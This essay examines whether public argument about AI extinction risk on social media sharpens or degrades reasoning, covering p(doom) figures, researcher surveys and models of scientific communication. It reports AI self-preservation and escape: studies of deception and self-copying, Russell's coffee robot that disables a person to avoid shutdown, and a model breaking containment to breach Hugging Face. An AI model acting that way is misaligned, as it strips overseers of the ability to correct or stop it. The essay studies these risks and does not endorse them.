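# Does researchers' public argument about AI risk on social media sharpen or degrade the case, and how should noise and bad faith be handled?

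## What are researchers arguing about in public, and how can an argument get better or worse?

Computer scientists, company executives, investors and commentators are arguing in public about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. Like researchers in most fields, AI researchers argue about technical questions mainly in journals and at conferences. But some of the best-known also argue about the basic question of danger on Facebook and X, on podcasts, on stage and in open letters, where anyone can watch and many can join in. Some observers think this exposes weak arguments and informs the public, while others think it rewards slogans, hardens positions, and lets uninformed and dishonest people drown out everyone else.

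### The dispute in plain words

People disagree about what could go wrong, how soon, and what anyone should do about it.

Experts mostly fear two kinds of AI catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People could use very capable AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen or attack infrastructure, or they could lose control of it. Loss of control could happen without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio's team drew on evidence from before December 2025 and judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

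Researchers can honestly disagree about what the evidence shows. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that matter for loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-copying. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible". There are signs of danger, but they often come from artificial test settings that may not resemble real use. They added that experimenters may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without acting irresponsibly. A sceptic can therefore say that the danger hasn't been demonstrated, and a worried researcher can reply that there are early signs of it and that nobody could safely demonstrate it in full.

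Timing is just as uncertain. Nobody knows when AI will match human experts at nearly every mental task, which researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), or when it will surpass them all, which they call superintelligence. Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answers about a dozen objections, including that AGI is impossible and that it is many decades away. His main reply to the second is that laws and treaties also take years or decades, so uncertainty about the date is a reason to start early.

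Proposals for what to do range from oversight to prohibition. In September 2026 supporters of regulation in the US Congress were proposing both, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The FRONTIER Act would establish oversight of advanced models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until the government set safety rules. Opponents answer that such rules would burden small companies and delay the benefits. Other critics want attention on present harms. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguishes people who worry about the far future from people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes, and Bengio wrote that some had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room".

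Someone's position on one of these disagreements doesn't reliably predict their position on the others. They can think extinction very unlikely and still want strict rules because of misuse, or think it fairly likely and oppose a pause because a rival country might not join. Much public confusion comes from people answering a claim about danger with a claim about policy.

### The vocabulary

In this debate, an existential risk, or x-risk, is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future. People often reduce their view of it to one number, their p(doom), which is the probability they assign to such an outcome. Among the views Axios collected in September 2026, AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put the probability at 99.99% and former Google researcher Geoffrey Hinton put it at 10–20%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs,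 said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, so seniority does not settle the disagreement.

The numbers also don't all measure the same thing. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Some estimates also assume that superintelligence gets built, while others include the chance that it doesn't. Someone might see a 50% chance that anybody ever builds it, a 20% chance of catastrophe if somebody does, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. That person can honestly report a p(doom) of 20% or of 10% (0.5 × 0.2), depending on whether they think the question assumes superintelligence is built.

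Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. It differs from control, since strong enough safeguards might still contain a misaligned system, as Uuk and colleagues point out. Alignment also doesn't prevent misuse, because a system that does what its user intends will do so for malicious users too.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a capable agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee, most compactly in a Facebook comment that appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot earns 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. A person nearby will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot ignores that person, it can expect 1 − *p* points.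 If it first presses a button that disables the person, it can expect 1 point. Pressing the button therefore gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the robot has no fear of death or desire for power.

The labels for people are looser than the labels for ideas. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well end in disaster, and the word is often an insult. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, lists as doomers both Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The label is not very informative, since Amodei builds the technology that Yudkowsky wants to stop. "Accelerationists" believe that technological progress is inevitable and good for society, and want more of it sooner. They have a commercial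 interest in speeding up research, but also a moral argument. As Prospect summarised their position, we owe it to future generations to go faster because AI will save lives. AFP listed LeCun alongside this camp because he dismisses the warnings as overblown, but his forecast that the danger is small doesn't commit him to a policy of going faster. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) rejected the two-camp picture and described a range of competing voices.

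### Where the argument takes place

In a comment thread under a Facebook post, people can answer one another by name and at paragraph length, and strangers can interject, but the thread is a poor archive. The 2019 thread with Russell's coffee robot is easy to find today because a reader copied it to a forum, tidied the formatting and fixed some typos.

Posts on X are usually short. An author who needs more room strings several into a thread, and any reader can repost one of them without the rest. The platform also uses engagement ranking, ordering each feed by the reactions it predicts posts will draw. X matters because the people who make AI news use it. They often break, explain and fight about that news there first, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). They are a small part of X's audience. X had 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026, fewer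 than the 141.5 million on Meta's rival Threads. Bluesky, another competitor, has a similar short format but gives users more choice over how it orders their feeds.

Moderated forums are more orderly but reach fewer people. The person who copied out the 2019 thread told researchers in relevant areas to apply for membership, which took about a day to confirm, and sent everybody else to a public version of the same page. That keeps the specialists' discussion readable, but somebody has to decide who counts as a specialist. Blogs give an author all the space the argument needs. In his essay, Bengio could follow each objection through several steps, but he also chose the objections and worded them.

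A podcast guest can talk for hours and a good host can ask follow-up questions, though a host without technical training may miss a mistake. A stage debate provides a competent opponent, but the debaters have limited time, a fixed motion and an audience to please, and they can't stop to look up a source.

Open letters allow no reply. They show how many people will sign a particular wording, and the wording makes a large difference. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of the biggest companies selling the technology did not sign it. Two months later, as Kaste recalled in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement that acknowledged a "risk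 of extinction from AI" but did not call for any halt.

### The debate from 2019 to 2026

- 2019: LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador write in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover, and Russell, Bengio and others argue with them on Facebook.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: Thousands of people, Elon Musk among them, sign the letter asking for a six-month pause.
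- May 2023: Researchers and chief executives sign the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- June 2023: Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark face LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell at the Munk Debate in Toronto.
- October 2023: The investor Marc Andreessen publishes his accelerationist "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.
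- January 2025: Bengio's international team publishes the first *International AI Safety Report*.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that NPR (2025) covered.
- July 2026: An OpenAI model breaks containment and breaches the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that reporters mentioned in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).
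- September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning on X that draws more than 100 million views.
- October 2026: Uuk and colleagues publish their grading of the evidence for loss of control.

### Six tests of an argument

Judging whether these arguments do any good requires a standard that does not depend on who is right about AI. Six tests meet this requirement, each based on what changed between the start and end of an exchange.

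An argument can get better when its claims become more precise. Amodei has put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", which nobody could score as right or wrong. By contrast, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, using thresholds that included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, Axios reported. The thresholds make the forecasts checkable. They also make a 10% answer in that survey a much milder claim than a p(doom) of 10%, because an event can cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's survival.

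An argument gets better when someone brings out an implicit premise, a step that the argument needs but the speaker leaves unsaid. The coffee robot argument assumes that the robot loses no points for disabling a person. If its designers subtract *c* points for that, pressing the button yields 1 − *c*, so the robot gains by pressing it only when *p* is greater than *c*. LeCun raised this objection when he replied that any competent builder would add safeguards to the objective. The two sides can then argue about whether designers will foresee every harmful act and penalize each one enough, which is a better question than whether machines have instincts.

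Errors are simpler, at least when somebody can check them. Someone who reads "weakly plausible" in Uuk and colleagues' paper and posts that scientists consider loss of control unlikely is mistaken, because the grade describes the strength of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues state that it is not a probability estimate. Anyone can point this out by quoting one line from the abstract. But the correction passes the test only if the person who posted the error withdraws it, or at least the people who saw the error also see the reply.

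People should also change their minds, and for reasons that bear on the question. Bengio wrote that before ChatGPT he, like most AI researchers, had expected such capabilities to be decades away. ChatGPT's release was evidence about timing, and he came to see a short timeline as a real possibility. Someone who switches sides because their friends did, or because an opponent was rude, hasn't improved the argument. Keeping the same view can also be reasonable if nobody has offered a new reason to change it.

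An argument can also get better or worse for bystanders, who usually outnumber the participants. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an airline announce a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A bystander who learns that Hinton says 10–20%, and that he regards all such figures as gut guesses, is better informed than one who learns only the number. Whether bystanders become more alarmed or more reassured does not count for or against the argument.

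The last test is whether an exchange fairly shows the range of informed opinion. A debate between Yampolskiy and LeCun will be lively, but it will show the audience only the two ends of that range. Neither would speak for the median AI researcher, who put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5% in a December 2023 survey that Bengio cites.

An exchange can pass one of these tests and fail another. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He named an outcome and a deadline, which is more than most people do when they give a p(doom), but readers can't tell from the number alone how he reached it.

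Neither volume nor politeness makes an argument better. Much of what circulates is noise, meaning posts that carry no information about the question, whether or not they are sincere. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted over 150 million views for Coxon's post and still found it vague. A polite discussion can also miss a mistake that a rude reply catches. In 2019 Russell sarcastically asked Zador whether 2 + 2 stops being 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. This was rude, but it was a fair complaint that Zador had changed the example's assumptions before rejecting its conclusion.

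## Who speaks in public, and do they represent the field?

Some of the best-known people in this argument give estimates far from the median of their profession. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists several. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, has spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. LeCun says he isn't worried. The median researcher, at 5% in 2023, is much closer to LeCun than to Kokotajlo, but doesn't share LeCun's confidence.

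Attention can also focus on one or two people at a time. Coxon's resignation post was already spreading when Hubinger backed it, which Axios said made the warning "vastly more explosive". The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) then gave Hubinger's estimate without his ten-year deadline. Someone who reads only that headline doesn't learn how many other researchers agree with him.

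A statement with many signatures gives a better idea of how many people share a view. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Clearly, far more than a handful of people worry about the speed of AI research. But a petition counts only people who agree with it, while surveys also reach people who would never sign or post anything. This petition also didn't give a probability of extinction.

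### What worries 4,000 researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what its team at University College London (UCL) believes is the largest survey of AI researchers. It concludes that "a few powerful voices" dominate a public debate that doesn't reflect the field. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The respondents worked in 92 countries, but the survey was only in English.

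Of these researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). Among the UK public in 2023, 28% saw more risks than benefits.

The UCL team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues call this result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative long-term risks.

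The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about unspecified safety fears, and 1.0% about humans losing agency or meaning. Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment. But merging categories would raise the figures for other worries too. Malicious use and misuse together could reach about 20%.

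The question also allowed only one worry, so the answers show what comes to mind first. They can't be used to estimate how many researchers take extinction seriously as a lesser or more distant worry. Privacy got 4.0% and environmental harm 1.3%, for example, but that doesn't mean 96% of AI researchers don't care about privacy.

O'Donovan and colleagues base their claim about a "few powerful voices" on the contrast between the prominence of extinction in public and its small share of the answers. They didn't count articles, posts or interviews, so they didn't measure who gets heard. Their evidence does support the narrower complaint that someone who follows only the extinction argument will get a poor idea of what AI researchers worry about.

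### The survey that asked for probabilities

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Katja Grace led its 2024 round, in which 1,580 researchers took part. According to Alexander, over half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research prioritized more.

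One survey seems to show that 3% of researchers worry about extinction, and the other that more than half do. Both can be right, because a researcher might worry most about misinformation, thinking fake videos are already damaging elections, and also think AI has a 10% chance of ending human control some day. She would be among the 97% in the UCL survey and among the worried half in the AI Impacts survey. Many respondents seem to hold both kinds of worry. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that more than half thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern appropriate about each of six scenarios, which included misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality.

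But the two results are a little hard to reconcile. If half the field puts the chance at 10% or more, and at most 12% name anything like it as their main worry, then most people who give the high number are more worried about something else. Someone who had thought hard about a one-in-ten chance of losing everything probably wouldn't worry about it less than about hype. I expect many people came up with their number when they were asked.

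Question wording also affects the results. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Estimates of timing varied even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

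The survey question also covered "disempowerment", not just extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges in the *FAQ* on its methods that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. A post saying that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction therefore claims more than the survey supports.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because of its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate concern.

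AI Impacts has a good answer to that worry. It paid respondents, didn't mention risk in the invitation, and got answers from 15% of the people it contacted in 2023, compared with 7.6% for UCL, counting everyone who started. More importantly, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Enthusiasts therefore can't explain the 5%, although the question's wording still could.

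Self-selection can matter far more at events about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the 2023 researchers with an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the same question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was about 50%. The changed wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but polling the audience at an AI risk event is clearly a bad way to learn what the profession thinks.

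Which part of the profession answers also matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. A sample drawn mostly from universities could miss that difference.

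Both big surveys also date from 2024, which is old for AI, and the UCL team finished before reasoning models arrived. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is an opinion about policy, so it doesn't update the 5% or the 3%, but it makes it hard to argue that only a few loud people want to slow down.

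Neither the most alarmed public figures nor people who treat the danger as negligible represent the typical researcher. The typical researcher worries most about how people will use AI and, when surveyed, gives a small but far from trivial probability to a much worse outcome.

### How well do the experts know the arguments?

An opinion can be representative of the field and still be poorly informed. Severin Field, who led the 25 interviews, had earlier tested how well AI experts know the ideas behind warnings about AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, about 10%. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study.

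Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each idea, or had only heard of it.

| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
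| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 80% |
| Markov random fields (a way to model how many variables depend on one another) | 41% | 44% |
| Empirical risk minimization (fitting a model by minimising its average error on the training data) | 43% | 26% |
| Logistic regression (a basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) | 2% | 0% |
| Machine-learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

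The abstract of Field's paper wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

The 63% needs some care, because respondents could have met the idea without knowing the term. About half of them (51%) agreed that advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some must have accepted much the same conclusion without knowing its name. Researchers also specialise, and often don't know the technical terms their close colleagues use. For example, 44% of the academics had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning courses.

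Field also asked whether respondents agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers fell into two groups. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The first group also tended to want AGI sooner.

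These are groups of correlated beliefs, and individual researchers don't divide neatly between them. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone can sensibly find the public warnings exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on the problem.

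### Does ignorance cause the scepticism?

Field found that people who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, explaining the concepts better would resolve part of the public argument.

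The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample also had very few safety researchers, who know the concepts and whose job almost implies that they are worried. Their average score on each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh when rounded to two decimals, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

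Concern could equally come first, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who find it silly. Hopes and fears about AGI may also influence whether people believe it can be turned off. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on whether we can always turn AIs off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. The AI Impacts result is also evidence against a simple explanation based on ignorance, because researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else.

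An experiment can give stronger evidence, and Field included a small one. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings: Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED news article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

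Readers' views hardly changed after they read the passages. The slight drift towards concern was too small to distinguish from chance, and it didn't differ significantly between passages. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but it didn't measurably move them further than the others. Field interprets this as a sign of robust worldviews, and thinks people may be defensive about their beliefs.

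A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing their answers afterwards would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Few people change their answers that much in under five minutes on a subject they have already heard about. The result therefore can't show that arguments don't work on experts. It also doesn't support the hope that a short explanation will persuade sceptics, which only this part of the survey tested directly.

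Some of the sceptics' comments also suggest real disagreement. One complained that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph", and that by the same logic transistors would eventually have to shrink below the smallest meaningful length in physics. That reader had understood the argument and attacked one of its premises, an objection that more reading about instrumental convergence wouldn't answer.

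### Experts outside their own area

Job titles are a poor guide to who is informed in a public argument. In Field's survey, the academics knew machine learning but often didn't know the safety literature, while the safety researchers knew that literature and were somewhat less familiar with machine learning. Each group therefore has some grounds for calling the other uninformed.

A claim about AI risk usually draws on several kinds of knowledge. The claim that a capable AI would resist being switched off, for example, raises at least three questions. The first is whether training produces systems with stable goals, which is a question for people who train them. The second is whether such goals give a system reason to avoid being switched off, which is closer to decision theory, as with Russell's coffee robot. The third is whether a company would notice the problem and delay a profitable product,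 which depends on management, competition and law. A brilliant engineer may be an expert on the first question and a novice on the other two, and the reverse may be true of a philosopher.

Whether someone's participation is "uninformed" therefore depends on the particular claim. A Turing Award winner who says that we can simply unplug a dangerous system, without considering why the system might prevent it, is uninformed on that point. LeCun's reply to Russell was different because he named the safeguards he expected designers to add. A safety theorist who makes confident claims about current models without knowing how developers train them is just as uninformed. The audience will often miss both mistakes because it has little to go on except the speaker's reputation.

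Researchers seem quicker to notice poor understanding of AI in the public than in themselves. In the UCL survey, 5.4% said their greatest worry was non-experts misunderstanding AI, while 1.6% said it was whether experts really understand it. Checking whether someone can identify the step they reject in an argument and give a reason for rejecting it is more useful than checking their title. Many well-known researchers would fail that check on some questions, and an unknown commenter who has spent a career shutting down faulty industrial plants might pass it.

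## Why would open argument improve reasoning, and why might it fail?

Public argument can introduce AI researchers who have never come across instrumental convergence to people who find it convincing, and safety theorists who have never trained a model to people who do it for a living. There are fairly good reasons to think they will reason better as a result. But in simulations of scientific communities, a group that shares honest results can still settle on the wrong answer, and someone who passes on only true findings can still mislead their readers.

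### Mill on hearing the other side

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for open argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He gave four reasons for letting people express unpopular opinions. A silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it often still contains part of the truth. Even if the accepted opinion is completely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. In time they may forget what it means and just repeat the words.

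Mill argued that people don't understand the grounds for their own explanation until they can show why the rival explanation fails. "He who knows only his own side of the case," he wrote, "knows little of that." Even in science, there is usually some rival explanation of the same facts. His example was combustion, which chemists once explained by the release of a substance called phlogiston and now explain by oxygen. He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side.

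He also thought it wasn't enough to learn the objections from one's own teachers, who present them together with the refutations. People have to hear them from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest. By that standard, Bengio's essay answering a dozen objections doesn't replace reading LeCun, however fairly Bengio worded them.

Mill also considered leaving the objections to specialists and having everyone else trust the answers, as people still suggest for AI. He replied that nobody can know whether an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors get a chance to say why it isn't. He added that it's practically impossible to keep experts' reading from everyone else.

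Mill was less hopeful about the people arguing. He admitted that free discussion often makes them more sectarian, because they reject a truth all the more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He thought the benefit went to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". Yudkowsky and LeCun could both end ten years of argument more certain than before without weakening Mill's case, as long as undecided readers learned something. But those readers need to hear both sides, because Mill thought that errors harden into prejudices when people attend to only one.

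Bad behaviour didn't change his mind about free discussion. He thought suppressing facts or misrepresenting an opponent was worse than being rude, but he noticed that competent people constantly do these things in good faith, so observers can rarely prove dishonesty. Among the ruder tactics, he thought branding opponents as immoral was the worst. This does the most harm to people with unpopular opinions, who have few defenders. His remedy was to judge people by how they argue, whichever side they take.

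### Why people may reason better in company

Mill supported his case with examples from history, religion and everyday life, and psychologists have since tested part of it. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Listening to others is useful, but they may be mistaken or lying, so listeners judge how far to trust a speaker and check whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent. According to Mercier and Sperber, reasoning is the ability to produce and evaluate such arguments.

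If this is right, we should expect people to be biased when they build their own case and much better at finding faults in someone else's. There is some evidence for both. When experimenters asked people to defend an opinion and didn't challenge them, many gave superficial arguments and failed to anticipate objections. But when mock jurors were shown an alternative to the verdict they had chosen, nearly all could find arguments against the alternative. Two people who disagree can therefore divide the work, with each finding the weaknesses that the other overlooked.

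The most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people get this right alone. Mercier and Sperber report that when participants worked in groups, 80% of the answers were correct.

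In these experiments, participants usually work alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again, while a control group works alone throughout. The last step shows whether people understood the answer or just went along with it. In transcripts, most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. Greater effort probably doesn't explain any improvement, since groups usually achieve less than their members could, and paying people mostly fails to improve their reasoning.

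The improvement is also too large to come only from members who already knew the answer. If 10% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a random group of five has about a 41% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9⁵). For 80% of groups to succeed, many groups without such a member must have worked out the answer together. Mercier and Sperber describe similar cases, in which several people were each partly right and the group kept the correct parts.

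However, these puzzles have answers that someone can demonstrate in a minute or two. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that group experiments have given very mixed results overall, and that the clear successes come from logical and mathematical tasks. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way whether superintelligence would be safe. But arguments about AI do contain smaller questions with demonstrable answers, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises or whether a paper contains the claim attributed to it.

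For argument to improve reasoning, the group also has to disagree. When people who already agree talk, they add arguments for their shared view and nobody examines them critically, so the group tends to become more confident or more extreme. When members disagree, discussion often brings their views closer together. If this applies online, worried researchers and sceptics could talk a great deal in separate forums and only move further apart.

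Psychologists also dispute the evolutionary part of the theory. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepted that reasoning may have evolved for argument but held that people now also use it to reflect and to make decisions with serious consequences. This is a reasonable objection to any suggestion that people can't think well alone, but it doesn't much affect the case for public argument, because the groups did better than individuals whatever reasoning evolved for.

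### How sharing results can spread a mistake

People who work on the same question can also mislead one another by accident. Philosophers of science study this with agent-based models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes as programs that simulate the behaviour of individuals to see what happens at the level of the community. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), used one to test whether scientists always do better when they know more of their colleagues' results. His model, which he took from two economists, works like this:

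1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that a new treatment is better than the old one. In fact it is slightly better.
2. Scientists who think the new treatment is probably better test it. The others use the old one, whose success rate everybody already knows, so they learn nothing about the new one.
3. Scientists see their own results and those of the colleagues they have links to, and they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.
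4. They repeat this until everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers, A to D, who start out 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident in the new treatment. Only C and D test it, and by bad luck both get disappointing results. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. Each disappointing result multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, so after hearing both results D has odds of 0.86, or 46% confidence. The other three fall to between 18% and 32%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so the group never discovers its mistake.

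This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If D hadn't heard about C's result, D would have been about 56% confident and would have run another test, which might have corrected the error. All four behaved reasonably given what they knew, but they did worse because they shared everything.

In the full simulations, Zollman compared a ring, in which scientists see only their two neighbours' results, with a complete network, in which everybody sees everything. The ring found the better treatment more often but took much longer. He also tried a wheel, a ring with one scientist whose results everybody sees, like a famous researcher with a huge audience. The wheel was more accurate than the complete network but less accurate than the ring, and its speed was also between the two.

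A bad run of results affects far more people in a dense network. In groups of six, about four times as many scientists in the complete network changed course after disappointing results as in the most reliable sparse network. When only one person was still testing the better treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

The result is fragile, though. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had made the options extremely hard to tell apart, with success rates of 50% for the old one and 50.1% for the new one. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in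 larger communities. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network got the right answer 99.12% of the time, after 20 rounds on average. The ring always got it right but took 1,977 rounds, longer than most communities would wait to avoid an error rate of less than 1%.

Sparse communication therefore helps mainly when the options are hard to tell apart, the community is small and each batch of evidence is small. AI risk seems to meet the first and third conditions, since the evidence that Uuk and colleagues graded was limited and open to more than one reading. It doesn't meet the second, because AI has thousands of researchers. Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest better remedies than limiting communication, such as having some people keep testing an option that looks unpromising. Someone who fears that AI researchers will agree too early could pay a team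 to keep studying the unpopular hypothesis, without asking anybody to stop posting.

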